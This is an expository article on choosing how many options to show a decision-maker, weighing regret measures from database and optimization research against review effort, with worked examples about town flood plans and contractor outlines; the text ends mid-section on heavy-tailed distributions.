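# How many options to show a decision-maker: trading regret against review effort

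## What it means to choose the number of options

When one party prepares options and another picks from them, someone has to decide how long the list should be. A hotel site's operators choose how many rooms to put on the first page, and an engineering firm chooses how many flood barrier designs to bring to the town council. A short list may leave out the option the chooser would have liked best, but a long list takes more time to read and may also lead people to choose worse. In the experiment of *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025), a study of designers working with generative AI, participants picked the best design less accurately from 8 or 16 options than from 2.

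AI systems have made candidates easy to produce, but the time to review them is still scarce. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. They found that the load on each code reviewer doubled and that a growing share of the remaining human review was approval without comment. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the same problem across the economy, because computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task while human time limits how far the cost of checking can fall.

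### Who generates, who reviews, and what they value

The generator, such as a planning team, a search algorithm or an AI system, produces n candidates and decides which k of them to show. The reviewer examines those k options and picks one. At k = 1 the reviewer can only take the option shown, and at k = n the generator leaves the whole choice to the reviewer. Eric Drexler keeps the two roles apart in an essay on how to organise AI systems for large tasks. In his scheme, generative models produce diverse plans, separate critics help select among them, and most of the output is discarded.

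A criterion is a dimension on which options get a score, such as cost or safety, and d is the number of criteria. Higher scores are always better, so a low price gets a high score on cost. The usual way to combine an option's scores into a single value is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights are the reviewer's priorities, or how much the reviewer cares about each criterion.

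If the generator had the decision-maker's weights, it could compute the best candidate and show only that one, but it rarely has them. *Regret-Minimizing Representative Databases* (Nanongkai, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2010) describes a car buyer who wants both fuel economy and horsepower. She could tell the dealer's database to weight them 70% and 30%, but she does not always know her own weights, and working them out may be more trouble than she wants to take. Small errors also matter, because a minor change in the weights can alter the top results considerably (Tonnarelli, 2022, *Understanding the compromise between Skyline and Ranking queries*). People find it easier to compare concrete things. In an example from *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (Liao, Lall and colleagues, 2025), a house hunter may be unable to say whether location matters more than floor area in general, yet easily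 choose between two actual houses.

One way around the missing weights is to show every candidate that has no rival at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Database researchers call this set the skyline. It is safe but often too large to be useful, because its size grows exponentially with the number of criteria even when the scores are random. Nanongkai and colleagues therefore fixed k, the number of options shown, in advance and asked how badly a reviewer could do as a result.

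### Regret

Their measure compares two numbers for a given reviewer: the value of the best candidate among all n, and the value of the best option among the k shown. The difference is the regret. Dividing it by the value of the best candidate gives the regret ratio:

regret ratio = 1 − (value of the best shown option ÷ value of the best candidate)

A ratio of 0 means that the list contains something as good as anything left off it. A ratio of 0.3 means that the reviewer loses 30% of the available value. The definition assumes that the reviewer chooses the best option on the list, so a worse choice adds to the loss.

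In the car example the database holds five models, and the dealer shows two, a Toyota Prius and a Honda Civic Hybrid. A buyer with a weight of 0.2 on miles per gallon and 0.8 on horsepower gets a utility of 117.4 from the Prius. The Nissan Altima Hybrid, which the dealer left out, would have given her 165.4, so her regret is 48 and her regret ratio is 0.29. A buyer with the weights reversed would choose the Prius and lose only 5% compared with the best car in the database.

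The dealer does not know what the next buyer will care about. The maximum regret ratio is the largest regret ratio over all the priorities a reviewer might have, so the loss will be no larger than this whatever the reviewer cares about. For a weighted sum with any non-negative weights, this limit does not depend on units, because switching from miles per gallon to kilometres per litre only rescales the weights.

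The main objection to minimizing the worst case, made in *Finding Average Regret Ratio Minimizing Set in Database* (2018), is that one improbable set of priorities can give a list a high maximum regret ratio even though the list suits nearly everyone who will use it. The average regret ratio addresses this by averaging over a probability distribution of reviewers' priorities, but it requires more knowledge because somebody has to supply that distribution.

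The letter k can confuse readers who go on to the database papers. In some of them, including *A Fully Dynamic Algorithm for k-Regret Minimizing Sets* (2020), k is a rank. Those papers measure loss relative to the k-th best candidate instead of the best, so k = 1 gives the ordinary regret ratio.

### Three plans for a town

Suppose a town needs flood defences and its engineers have three plans, so n = 3. Each plan has a score out of 10 for protection and another for low cost.

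- Plan A: protection 10, cheapness 2
- Plan B: protection 7, cheapness 7
- Plan C: protection 2, cheapness 10

The engineers know the scores. They do not know how the council weighs protection against cheapness.

If they show one plan, it should be B. A council that cares only about protection would get 7 from B instead of 10 from A, a loss of 30%. A council that cares only about low cost would lose the same 30% compared with C, and no council would lose more. Showing A alone would be far riskier, because a council that cares only about low cost would get 2 instead of 10.

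The best pair of plans to show is A and C. With that pair, a council with equal weights has the most regret. It values A and C at 6 each and the missing B at 7, so it loses about 14% of the value it could have had. Showing all three plans leaves no regret.

The best pair of plans does not include B, the best single plan. Adding a second plan to B does not reduce the worst-case loss. If the list is A and B, a council that cares only about cost still loses 30%. Showing two plans instead of one reduces that loss here only if the generator chooses both from scratch.

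So far, showing more plans has always been better, because the time spent reading them hasn't counted. Suppose the council now takes 10 minutes to read each plan. Regret has to be converted to minutes before it can be added to reading time, and the stakes are used for this conversion. The stakes are how much more the council values its own best plan than a plan that scores zero, measured in minutes of reviewing time. The total loss is the maximum regret ratio times the stakes, plus the time spent reading.

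| Plans shown | Maximum regret ratio | Reading time | Total loss at stakes of 50 minutes | Total loss at stakes of 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30% | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| A and C | 14% | 20 | 27 | 34 |
| A, B and C | 0% | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Showing one plan is best when 50 minutes are at stake, and showing three is best when 100 minutes are. Showing two is best only when the stakes are between about 64 and 70 minutes.

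The percentages depend on where zero lies on the scale. Liao and colleagues follow the common practice of rescaling every criterion so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. Under that rule, plan B's score on each criterion becomes 0.625, its maximum regret ratio rises from 30% to 37.5%, and the ratio for A and C rises from 14% to 20%, though the plans have not changed. Anyone who moves the zero therefore has to restate the stakes as well.

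### When to stop adding

The general rule is to add options until the next one would take more effort to review than it saves in regret. In the town, going from one plan to two cuts the maximum regret ratio by 15.7 percentage points, and going from two to three cuts it by another 14.3. At stakes of 50 minutes, those cuts amount to 7.9 and 7.1 minutes, less than the 10 minutes it takes to read another plan, so the engineers should stop at one. At stakes of 100 minutes, each cut is more than 10 minutes, so they should go on to three.

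Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026) model the same trade-off for an AI shopping assistant in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*. The assistant picks the number of recommendations that maximises the value of the shopper's final choice minus the cost of searching the list. Search cost grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so the tenth option adds much less than the second. That favours longer lists than a flat charge of 10 minutes does. With 15 product features and costs that they consider plausible, the best list in their model has 15 products.

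The rule is reliable only if each further option reduces regret by less than the one before, and this condition can easily fail. *K-Regret Queries Using Multiplicative Utility Functions* (2016) replaces the weighted sum with a product, which suits reviewers who will not let a high score on one criterion make up for a very low one on another. Suppose the council values a plan at its protection score raised to the power w, times its cheapness score raised to the power 1 − w. With w at one half, it values A and C at about 4.5 and B at 7, so a council shown only A and C can lose 36% of the best plan's value. Any pair that includes B has a maximum regret of 30%, the same as B alone. Adding a second plan therefore does not reduce the maximum regret, but adding a third reduces it to zero. At stakes of 100 minutes, the totals for one, two and three plans are 40, 50 and 30 minutes. Engineers who stopped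 as soon as another plan raised the total would show one plan, although three are best. When the savings do not shrink steadily, it is safer to compute the total for every k and take the lowest.

The best number of options also depends on whether regret is measured by its worst case or its average. With weighted sums, if every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average regret ratio is 12.6% when the council sees only B, 1.8% when it sees A and C, and zero when it sees all three. At stakes of 100 minutes, regret and review time add up to 22.6, 21.8 and 30 minutes, so showing two plans is best, whereas three were best under the worst-case measure. A council at an extreme loses 30% when it sees only B, but few of the equally likely councils are that extreme, so they have little effect on the average.

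### Three reasons to show more than one

The town's engineers had reason to show several plans because they did not know the council's priorities. Two other gaps in knowledge also justify a longer list, and each of the three gives a different curve of regret against k.

When priorities are unknown, the generator has every candidate's scores but not the reviewer's weights. Regret reaches zero once the list includes a best candidate for every set of weights a reviewer might have. In the town example, that took all three plans. A fourth plan with scores of 6 and 6 would have raised n and changed nothing else, since B beats it for every council. Dong and colleagues describe the same mechanism for shoppers, where several recommendations make up for the features a shopper has left unspecified. The number of options needed depends heavily on the number of criteria.

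Unknown quality is a separate problem that arises even when everyone agrees on the priorities. Suppose the town cares only about cost and has outlines from ten contractors, but the council must read an outline closely to learn its true cost. The generator cannot distinguish good outlines from bad ones, so showing k of them gives the council k random draws. Each additional draw is less likely to beat the best so far, so the expected best of k improves by smaller and smaller amounts, and some expected regret remains until the council has read all ten.

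A fallible generator ranks the candidates but sometimes puts the wrong one first. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models a doctor who must pick a label for a medical record with help from an algorithm. The algorithm draws on vast amounts of data and the doctor has talked to the patient, but both make mistakes. The chance of ending on the right label is often highest when k is at least 2 and less than n, even if doctor and algorithm are equally accurate on their own. A list of one gives the doctor no chance to correct the algorithm, while the full list discards the algorithm's information and leaves more wrong labels the doctor might choose. Regret can therefore fall and then rise again as k grows, even before counting reading time. The benefit of a shortlist depends on the doctor judging independently. When the algorithm's ranking pulls the doctor's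 own ranking towards it, an effect called anchoring, Donahue and colleagues find that the pair does worse than either would alone.

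## How regret falls as more options are shown

When the generator has every candidate's scores and lacks only the reviewer's weights, as the town's engineers did, it can calculate the regret for a list of any length k in advance. Plotting that regret against k gives the regret curve. Its steepness depends mainly on how much reviewers' priorities can differ, and therefore on the number of criteria. This section again assumes that values are weighted sums, and that the reviewer always picks the best option on the list. Candidates of unknown quality give a different curve, which the next section covers.

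### What k options can guarantee

Nanongkai and colleagues proved that for any set of candidates there is a list of k options whose maximum regret ratio is at most

(d − 1) ÷ (t + d − 1), where t is the whole part of (k − d + 1)^(1/(d − 1)).

The formula requires k to be at least d. Suppose each of five plans is good on a different criterion and scores zero on the other four. A council that sees only four of the plans may care only about the criterion on which the fifth is good, and all four plans it sees would then score zero on that criterion.

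The proof constructs such a list. Suppose the list has room for ten cars, each scored on fuel economy and horsepower. The first place goes to the most economical car. The dealer then divides the range of fuel economy, from zero to that car's figure, into nine equal bands and fills the other nine places with the most powerful car in each band. For any buyer's favourite car, the list includes one from the same band with at least as much horsepower, so she gives up at most one band's width of fuel economy. That width is a ninth of the top figure, and the car with the top figure is also on the list, so her loss is at most a ninth of the value she gets from the list, or a tenth of the value of her favourite car.

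With more criteria, the dealer has to divide all but one of them into bands and use one place for each combination of bands. With three criteria, two of the ten places go to the top scorers on the first two. The remaining eight are enough for two bands on each of those criteria, which makes four combinations, but not for three bands, which makes nine. With five criteria, only six places are left, and even two bands on each of four of them would take 16.

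| Criteria (d) | Bands per criterion at k = 10 (t) | Guaranteed maximum regret at k = 10 | Options needed to guarantee 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10% | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 326 |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 1,679,620 |

The paper's introduction gives the formula without rounding down, which would make the guarantees 41% at three criteria and 72% at five, but the proof covers only the rounded version.

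The formula does not depend on the number of candidates, n. A dealer with a million cars has the same nine bands to fill as a dealer with a hundred, though the extra cars may improve the best one in each band. A planning team that uses AI to produce 10,000 plans instead of 100 therefore doesn't need a longer list to keep the same guarantee. Consistent with this, when Nanongkai and colleagues varied the number of artificial candidates from 100 to a million, with six unrelated criteria and k = 10, their two best selection methods kept the maximum regret below 20%.

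### The sharper rate

The bands are a crude way to choose, and *Efficient Algorithms for k-Regret Minimizing Sets* (Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) proves a better guarantee. It uses coresets, which are small subsets that preserve the outline of a much larger set of points. For a target regret of ε, a list whose length is of order 1/ε^((d − 1)/2) is enough, so the maximum regret of a well-chosen list of k options is at most of order k^(−2/(d − 1)). That exponent is double the one in the formula of Nanongkai and colleagues, which shrinks in proportion to k^(−1/(d − 1)).

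An example with two criteria shows where the doubling comes from. Suppose the candidates lie along a quarter-circle, from a plan that scores only on protection to one that scores only on low cost. A reviewer's weights point in some direction between the two axes, and her best plan lies in that direction. If the nearest plan on the list is off by some angle, she loses one minus the cosine of that angle. For small angles, this loss is roughly proportional to the square of the angle, so halving the angle removes about three quarters of the loss. With the options spaced as well as possible, the maximum regret is 29% for one option, 7.6% for two and 0.3% for ten.

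The quarter-circle is also close to the hardest case. Nanongkai and colleagues used it to show that, for two criteria, no method can guarantee that regret falls faster than 1/k². Agarwal and colleagues showed that their own rate is the best possible in the worst case, and that the same construction works for more criteria.

The rate gives the price of halving regret:

| Criteria (d) | Multiply k by, at the sharper rate | Multiply k by, under the older formula |
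|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 9 | 16 | 256 |

With three criteria, a generator that shows 10 options can halve its worst-case regret by showing 20. With nine criteria, it would need to show 160, more than most people will read. At that point, learning more about the reviewer takes less effort. If the council can say which five of the nine criteria it cares about, halving regret takes four times as many options instead of 16 times as many.

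These figures describe only how fast regret falls as k grows. "Of order" leaves out a constant that depends on d, so an engineer can't work out the regret at k = 10 from the sharper rate and has to measure it.

### Regret on real data

Nanongkai and colleagues chose 10 options from each of four real datasets and computed the maximum regret ratio. The best selection method kept this ratio below 1% on three of the datasets.

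| Dataset | Criteria | Candidates | Guarantee at k = 10 | Measured at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island | 2 | 63,383 | 10% | under 1% |
| NBA (basketball players) | 5 | 17,264 | 80% | under 1% |
| House (household records) | 6 | 127,931 | 83% | under 1% |
| Color (image features) | 9 | 68,040 | 89% | almost 17% |

The guarantee is so loose because it has to hold for the worst possible set of candidates, and real sets are easier. Their skylines can be small compared with the whole set. In three real datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that the skyline held 200 of 21,961 basketball players, 674 of the 68,040 images in Color, and 1,183 of 178,080 sets of readings from ocean buoys. A list of ten therefore has to represent far fewer candidates than the size of the database suggests.

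Some artificial data lacks that advantage. In data that database researchers call anti-correlated, a candidate that scores high on one criterion tends to score low on the others, much like the town's plans A and C. With six such criteria and 10,000 candidates, Nanongkai and colleagues measured a maximum regret close to 25% at k = 10 and no more than 16% at k = 20. The sharper rate predicts a fall from 25% to about 19%, so regret fell at least as fast as predicted. Plans for a town probably resemble this data more than they resemble basketball statistics, because a planning team drops any plan that is worse than another on every criterion before choosing.

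Regret levels off early when there are few criteria. With two criteria, ten options bring the maximum regret below 1%, and on the quarter-circle, going from five options to ten removes less than one percentage point. With six criteria, regret is still falling between 10 and 20 options, but each extra option removes only about 0.9 points on average. At stakes of 100 minutes, that is worth less than a minute of reviewing time, so a council that needs 10 minutes per plan should have stopped adding options long before. The extra options might be worth showing if each took less time to review or the stakes were much larger.

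Nanongkai and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that showing about twice as many options as there are criteria keeps the maximum regret below 20% in practice. This is a reasonable starting point, but it comes from a handful of datasets and covers only preferences expressed as weighted sums of the criteria. Measured regret also depends on how the options were chosen. The selection methods are approximate, so the best possible list of the same length may have less regret.

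### Average regret

The maximum regret ratio measures the loss of the unluckiest reviewer, and most reviewers do much better. On all three of their real datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found no regret for 95% of the directions in which a reviewer's weights could point, whichever of four selection methods they used. They also made an artificial set of 15,000 candidates, each of them some reviewer's favourite, and drew lists of 20 from it. Two of the methods differed by 4.8 percentage points in maximum regret, but by only 1.9 points when the worst-served 5% of reviewers were excluded.

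The average regret ratio accounts for all of these people. *Finding Average Regret Ratio Minimizing Set in Database* proves that adding an option to a list reduces average regret at least as much as adding it to a longer list that contains the first. The maximum regret ratio lacks this property. In the town, adding A to plan B leaves the maximum unchanged, and then adding C reduces it to zero, while the average falls by 6.3 points each time.

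So under average regret, the rule of stopping at the first addition that isn't worth the reading time does work, at least for a generator that extends its list one option at a time and always picks the most useful addition. No later addition will be worth more than the rejected one. The proof does not cover a generator that composes a fresh list for each k, because the best pair may leave out the best single option, as it did in the town example.

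A generator can also easily estimate its own average regret curve if it has a probability distribution of reviewers' priorities. It draws imaginary reviewers from the distribution, computes each one's regret for a given list and takes the mean. The formula in the same paper implies that 10,000 draws put the estimate within three percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of candidates.

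Whether people prefer lists built this way is less certain. The same researchers used statistics on 664 NBA players to make three lists of five. One minimised average regret, one minimised maximum regret, and one maximised the chance that a random reviewer's top choice was on the list. They then asked 702 people who had recognised a photograph of Stephen Curry which list had the best players overall. The average-regret list got 56% of the votes, the top-choice list 27% and the maximum-regret list 17%.

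That is a clear win, but the question was not quite the right one, because a person can think a list has better players overall and still not find their own favourite on it. Fame may also have influenced the votes, since four players on the winning list were among the ten with the best-selling jerseys in 2016, compared with one on the maximum-regret list. The top two lists shared four of their five players, so changing one player moved a large share of the votes.

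### Rank-regret

Both ratios are informative only if the scores themselves are meaningful. *RRR* (Asudeh, Nazi and colleagues, 2018) gives wine ratings as an example where this fails. The ratings appear to run up to 100, but shops rarely sell wines rated below 80, and the median is about 88. If the best wine in a set has 90 points and the best one shown has 87, the regret ratio is only about 3%, yet the drinker gets a wine from the bottom half.

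An alternative measure, rank-regret, is based on where the best of the shown options falls in each reviewer's own ranking of all the candidates. Rank-regret is the worst of these positions across all reviewers, so a rank-regret of 100 means that every reviewer is shown at least one of their top 100 candidates.

A list that does well on one measure, regret ratio or rank, can do badly on the other. Asudeh and colleagues took 400,000 records of American flights with three criteria and built two lists of the same length, both under 20 items. For at least one reviewer, the best option on the list built for a low regret ratio was only her 112,000th choice. The list built for rank gave every simulated reviewer an option in her top 1%. In sets of 10,000 flights or diamonds with up to six criteria, fewer than 40 items were enough to reach the top 1%.

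Rank also isn't affected by moving the zero of a scale, which changed the town's percentages so much in the last section. Adding the same number of points to every plan's protection score doesn't change any council's ranking.

For the town, the three measures compare as follows.

| Plans shown | Maximum regret | Average regret | Best shown plan, for the worst-served council |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30% | 12.6% | its second choice |
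| A and C | 14% | 1.8% | its second choice |
| A, B and C | 0% | 0% | its first choice |

An engineer who will accept a 15% loss shows two plans if the limit applies to every council, and one if it applies to the average. If regret is measured by rank instead, a second plan doesn't reduce it, so the engineer shows one plan if it is acceptable for a council to get its second choice, and three if it isn't.

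The gap widens when there are more candidates. Put 1,000 of them evenly along the quarter-circle, make every direction of priorities equally likely, and choose the best list for each measure separately:

| Options shown | Maximum regret | Average regret | Worst rank (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.3% | 10.0% | 500 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 333 |
| 3 | 3.4% | 1.1% | 250 |
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 167 |
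| 10 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 91 |

Two options are enough to hold the average loss to 5%, and three are enough to hold everyone's loss to 5%. Giving everyone something from their personal top 5% takes 19 options. Rank falls only in proportion to 1/(k + 1) here because so many candidates are nearly as good as each other.

The main weakness of rank is that it ignores how much the options differ in value. If an AI system produces 500 slight variations on plan A and the list includes none of them, a council may be left with its 501st choice but lose only 1% of the value, which nobody on the council would care about. Rank also can't be converted into minutes of reviewing time, so it doesn't fit the total-loss calculation. It is more useful as a check on a regret ratio when nobody can say what a score of 87 is worth.

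### The smallest list for a target regret

A generator can also use this curve in the other direction, by fixing the regret and finding the smallest k that achieves it. *GRMR* (Wang, Mathioudakis and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as finding the smallest list whose maximum regret ratio is no more than a chosen target. A method that solves either version can solve the other by binary search. For example, to get a list of a given length, it can try a regret target, check the length of the resulting list, and raise or lower the target until the length fits.

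On the quarter-circle, a regret target of 5% requires three options, 1% requires six and 0.1% requires 18. Cutting the target tenfold roughly triples the number of options. Under the sharper rate, the same cut multiplies it by 10 with three criteria and by 100 with five, so even a target that seems only slightly ambitious can require more options than anyone will review.

Agarwal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both warn that a particular set of candidates may need far fewer options than the general formulas allow. Computing the list for the candidates at hand is therefore better than taking its length, k, from a formula, though the computed list is usually still a little longer than necessary. Wang and colleagues give an exact method for two criteria but prove that their problem is NP-hard for three or more, so no known method solves every large case exactly in reasonable time.

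The engineers can meet the same target with fewer options if they measure the loss against each reviewer's tenth-best candidate instead of the best. On the Color data, Agarwal and colleagues found that comparing with the best candidate required a list up to 3.5 times as long.

Regret also depends on the direction of people's preferences. Wang and colleagues point out that some house buyers want to live near traffic for convenience, while others want to live far from it because of the noise. A weighted sum with only non-negative weights can't represent both. If each of two criteria can count for or against a candidate, reviewers' weights can point anywhere on a full circle instead of a quarter of it. If the candidates lie all round the circle, keeping the same maximum regret takes four times as many options. Each criterion with an unknown direction doubles the range of priorities the list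 has to cover, so asking which way a reviewer leans is one of the easiest ways to shorten it.

Because the target is fixed, the length k now varies from one set of candidates to the next. A later section uses this property.

### Preparing several plans for unknown conditions

Operations researchers study a closely related problem in which the goal is clear but the conditions are uncertain. For example, a relief agency wants its trucks to arrive quickly, but it must choose and practise its routes before a storm and learns which roads are blocked only afterwards. In *K-Adaptability in Two-Stage Robust Binary Programming*, Hanasusanto, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2015) study planners who prepare a fixed number of follow-up plans in advance and use the best one once conditions are known. Their K is the number of options, k.

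Suppose the agency has four routes that share no roads, and each takes 60 minutes in good weather. The storm can add at most 60 minutes of delay in total, divided among the routes in any way. If the agency has prepared only one route, all of the delay may fall on it, but if it has prepared several, the worst case is an even split among them, because the agency will take whichever is least delayed.

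| Routes prepared | Longest possible journey (minutes) | Maximum regret (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 60 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 75 | 0 |

Preparing a second route shortens the longest journey by 30 minutes, a third by another 10 and a fourth by another 5. The fourth route can reduce regret by more than 5 minutes, though. If it is completely clear while the other three each have 20 minutes of delay, preparing it removes 20 minutes of regret.

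K-adaptability uses the first of these measures, the worst outcome, and can need few plans. *Min–Max–Min Robust Combinatorial Optimization* (Buchheim and Kurtz, 2017) covers the case where the agency decides nothing beforehand except which plans to prepare, and only the costs are uncertain. If a plan consists of m yes-or-no choices, m + 1 well-chosen plans give as good a worst case as having every possible plan ready. With 20 such choices, 21 plans are enough, even though more than a million may be possible.

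Suppose the agency could blend plans by sending a share of its trucks on each. If any mixture of two possible sets of conditions is also possible, the best blend has the same worst case as having every plan ready, and a blend of m + 1 plans can always achieve it. The agency can instead keep the plans in that blend ready and use only the best one once it has seen the conditions. That plan does at least as well as the blend's average, so the agency doesn't need to blend.

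This is consistent with extra criteria making low regret much harder to guarantee, because the guarantee here is weaker. In the town, plan B alone gives every council a value of at least 7. Showing all three plans doesn't raise that minimum, since a council with equal weights still gets 7. One plan is therefore as good as three by worst-case value, even though showing only B leaves some councils with 30% regret. An agency that mainly needs to avoid disaster can accept that regret, but a council that later learns about plan A may not.

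A short list saves the reviewer time but is harder to compute than a long one. Buchheim and Kurtz prove that finding the best k plans is NP-hard for any fixed k, but that once k is larger than the number of choices in a plan, the problem is only as hard as the ordinary one with known costs.

### Portfolios for different ideas of fairness

It may also be unclear what counts as a good outcome. Suppose a county is placing clinics for 16 groups of residents. Some officials want to minimise the total distance that the groups travel, and others want to minimise the distance for the group that travels farthest. A family of measures called p-norms offers compromises between these goals. The p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of the groups' distances, each raised to the power p. At p = 1 it equals the total distance, and as p grows it approaches the largest distance. In *Which Lp Norm Is the Fairest?*,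 Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2023) propose that, instead of debating which p to use, planners prepare a portfolio, a small set of solutions that contains a nearly optimal one for every p.

How small it can be follows from a standard inequality. With r groups, a plan that is best for one value of p costs at most r^|1/p − 1/q| times the optimum when an official judges it by another value q. The planner chooses k values of p, spaces them evenly on the scale of 1/p and finds the best plan for each. No official is then further than 1/(2k) from one of them, so the portfolio contains a plan that costs at most r^(1/(2k)) times that official's optimum. For 16 groups:

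| Plans in the portfolio | Cost is at most this multiple of the official's optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 |

These are guarantees for any layout of towns and clinics, so real plans will often do better. The number of plans needed grows slowly with the number of groups. Two plans keep every official within a factor of two when there are 16 groups, and four plans do so when there are 256. This agrees with Gupta, Moondra and Singh, who find that the portfolio has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

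If the 16 groups could have arbitrary weights, the problem would have 16 criteria, and halving the regret at the sharper rate would take about 180 times as many options. The portfolio is small because the officials differ in only one number, p. Whenever reviewers' priorities vary in only a few ways, an estimate based on the number of criteria will therefore overstate how many options a generator needs.

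Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system uses rewards to learn a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, they compute small sets of policies for decisions that affect several groups of people. Each set contains a nearly optimal policy for every welfare goal in a family that ranges from maximizing the average benefit to maximizing the benefit of the worst-off group. The decision-maker can then compare a few policies without first choosing a formula for fairness.

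## What one more candidate is worth when its quality is unknown

The engineers have no scores for the ten contractors' outlines, so they can't calculate a regret curve, and the council sees k outlines drawn at random from the pool. In this section, we assume that the council judges every outline it reads without error. We drop that assumption in a later section.

### The expected best of k

The expected quality of a single outline is the mean. The quality of the better of two outlines equals their average plus half the gap between them. If quality is normally distributed, that gap averages 2/√π, or 1.13, standard deviations, so the better outline is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean.

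Three outlines have three gaps between pairs, and those gaps always add up to twice the distance from the worst outline to the best. Their sum averages 3.39, so that distance averages 1.69. By symmetry, the best outline is on average half that distance above the mean, or 0.85.

For any k, a computer can work out the expected quality of the best of k outlines. The best one is below some level x only if all of them are. If one outline is below x with probability F(x), all k are below it with probability F(x)^k, and the expected quality of the best is the average of that distribution.

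| Options shown (k) | Expected best of k | Gain from the last option | Chance that the last option is the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.13 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.02 | 5% |

The gain from each added outline shrinks for two reasons. Each of k random outlines is equally likely to be the best, so the tenth has only a one in ten chance of beating the other nine. When it does, its lead is smaller, because the best of the earlier nine is usually already good. When a new outline is the best so far, its average lead is 1.13 standard deviations if it is the second and 0.54 if it is the tenth.

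Regret here is the expected best of all n candidates minus the expected best of the k shown. With ten outlines in the pool, it is 1.54 standard deviations if the council reads one, 0.97 if it reads two and 0.38 if it reads five. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 outlines of the same average quality and spread. The best of them should be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so a council that reads five has a regret of 2.08. The council is no worse off than before, because the expected best of five random outlines has not changed. A larger pool adds the same amount to regret at every k, so the best number to show stays the same, provided the pool was already larger than k. To benefit from the extra outlines, the council needs some way to tell which are better before reading them.

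*The Best Idea*, by Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, argues that in innovation most organisations would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding idea than 100 merely good ones. That is true for an organisation that examines all 100, but one that examines five at random has a 95% chance of missing the outstanding idea.

### Setting the gain against reading time

To compare the gain with the reading time, suppose quality runs from 0 for a worthless plan to 1 for the best plan the council could hope for, and the stakes are the value, in minutes, of going from 0 to 1. If the stakes are 100 minutes and the standard deviation of quality is 0.2, one standard deviation is worth 20 minutes. The second outline then adds 11.3 minutes of value and the third adds only 5.6. Each outline takes 10 minutes to read, so the council should read two. At stakes of 1,000 minutes, the tenth outline adds 10.8 minutes,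 so the council should read all ten.

When outlines are drawn at random, each one added has a smaller expected gain than the one before, whatever the distribution of quality. It is therefore safe to stop at the first outline whose expected gain doesn't justify its reading time. This rule could fail if the generator composed the list from known scores.

The normal distribution gives no simple formula for the best k, but the Gumbel distribution does. It looks like a bell curve with a longer right-hand side, and its scale, b, is about 0.78 standard deviations. It is also what the largest of many normal draws comes to resemble, so it is a natural assumption when each contractor submits the best of many drafts. If m is the peak of the distribution,

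chance that one outline is below x = exp(−e^(−(x − m)/b))

chance that all k outlines are below x = exp(−k × e^(−(x − m)/b))

Multiplying by k inside the second formula is equivalent to raising m by b ln k, where ln is the natural logarithm. So the best of k outlines has the same distribution as a single outline, shifted up by b ln k.

Reading k outlines is therefore worth bV ln k minutes more than reading one, and it takes ck minutes, where c is the reading time per outline. At a list of length k, one more outline adds about bV/k minutes of value and c minutes of reading. The two are equal when

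k = bV/c

With a standard deviation of 0.2, b is 0.156. At stakes of 1,000 minutes and 10 minutes per outline, the best k is about 16, compared with 10 under the normal distribution.

In this formula, doubling the spread or the stakes doubles the best k, and so does halving the reading time. A big decision between nearly identical outlines may not need a longer list than a small decision between very different ones. The average quality, m, does not appear, so if every contractor improved by the same amount, the council should still read the same number of outlines.

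The total reading time is c × bV/c, which is bV. If the council gets a tool that halves the time needed to read an outline, it should read twice as many outlines in the same total time. In this example, the tool improves the council's choice by an amount worth 108 minutes.

### When a few candidates are far better than the rest

Product developers face the council's problem when they decide how many concepts to test before developing one. Dahan and Mendelson (2001), in *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, solve it for profits that follow an extreme-value distribution, a family that includes the Gumbel. Their developers test all the concepts in parallel and don't stop early. Because profits and costs are both in money, V drops out, and the best number of tests under a Gumbel is b/c, the ratio of scale to cost. They find that how cheaper testing affects profits, the number of concepts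 and total spending depends on this ratio and on the shape of the tail (how quickly exceptional outcomes become rare).

The tail of the quality distribution determines how far a new best candidate beats the old one. Under a Gumbel distribution, the average margin levels off at about b, the scale parameter, as the old best improves. Under a heavy tail, the margin grows with the old best. The tail index γ measures how heavy the tail is. It is 0 for thin tails such as the normal, and at 1 the average quality becomes infinite. When γ is 0.4, a candidate that beats a very good old best beats it by two-thirds of the old best's value on average.

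The usual model for the best of many heavy-tailed draws is the Fréchet distribution, as Statistical Engineering's *Extreme Value Distributions* explains. If single candidates follow it, the expected best of k is b × Γ(1 − γ) × k^γ, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Setting the gain from one more candidate equal to its cost gives

k = (γ × Γ(1 − γ) × bV/c)^(1/(1 − γ))

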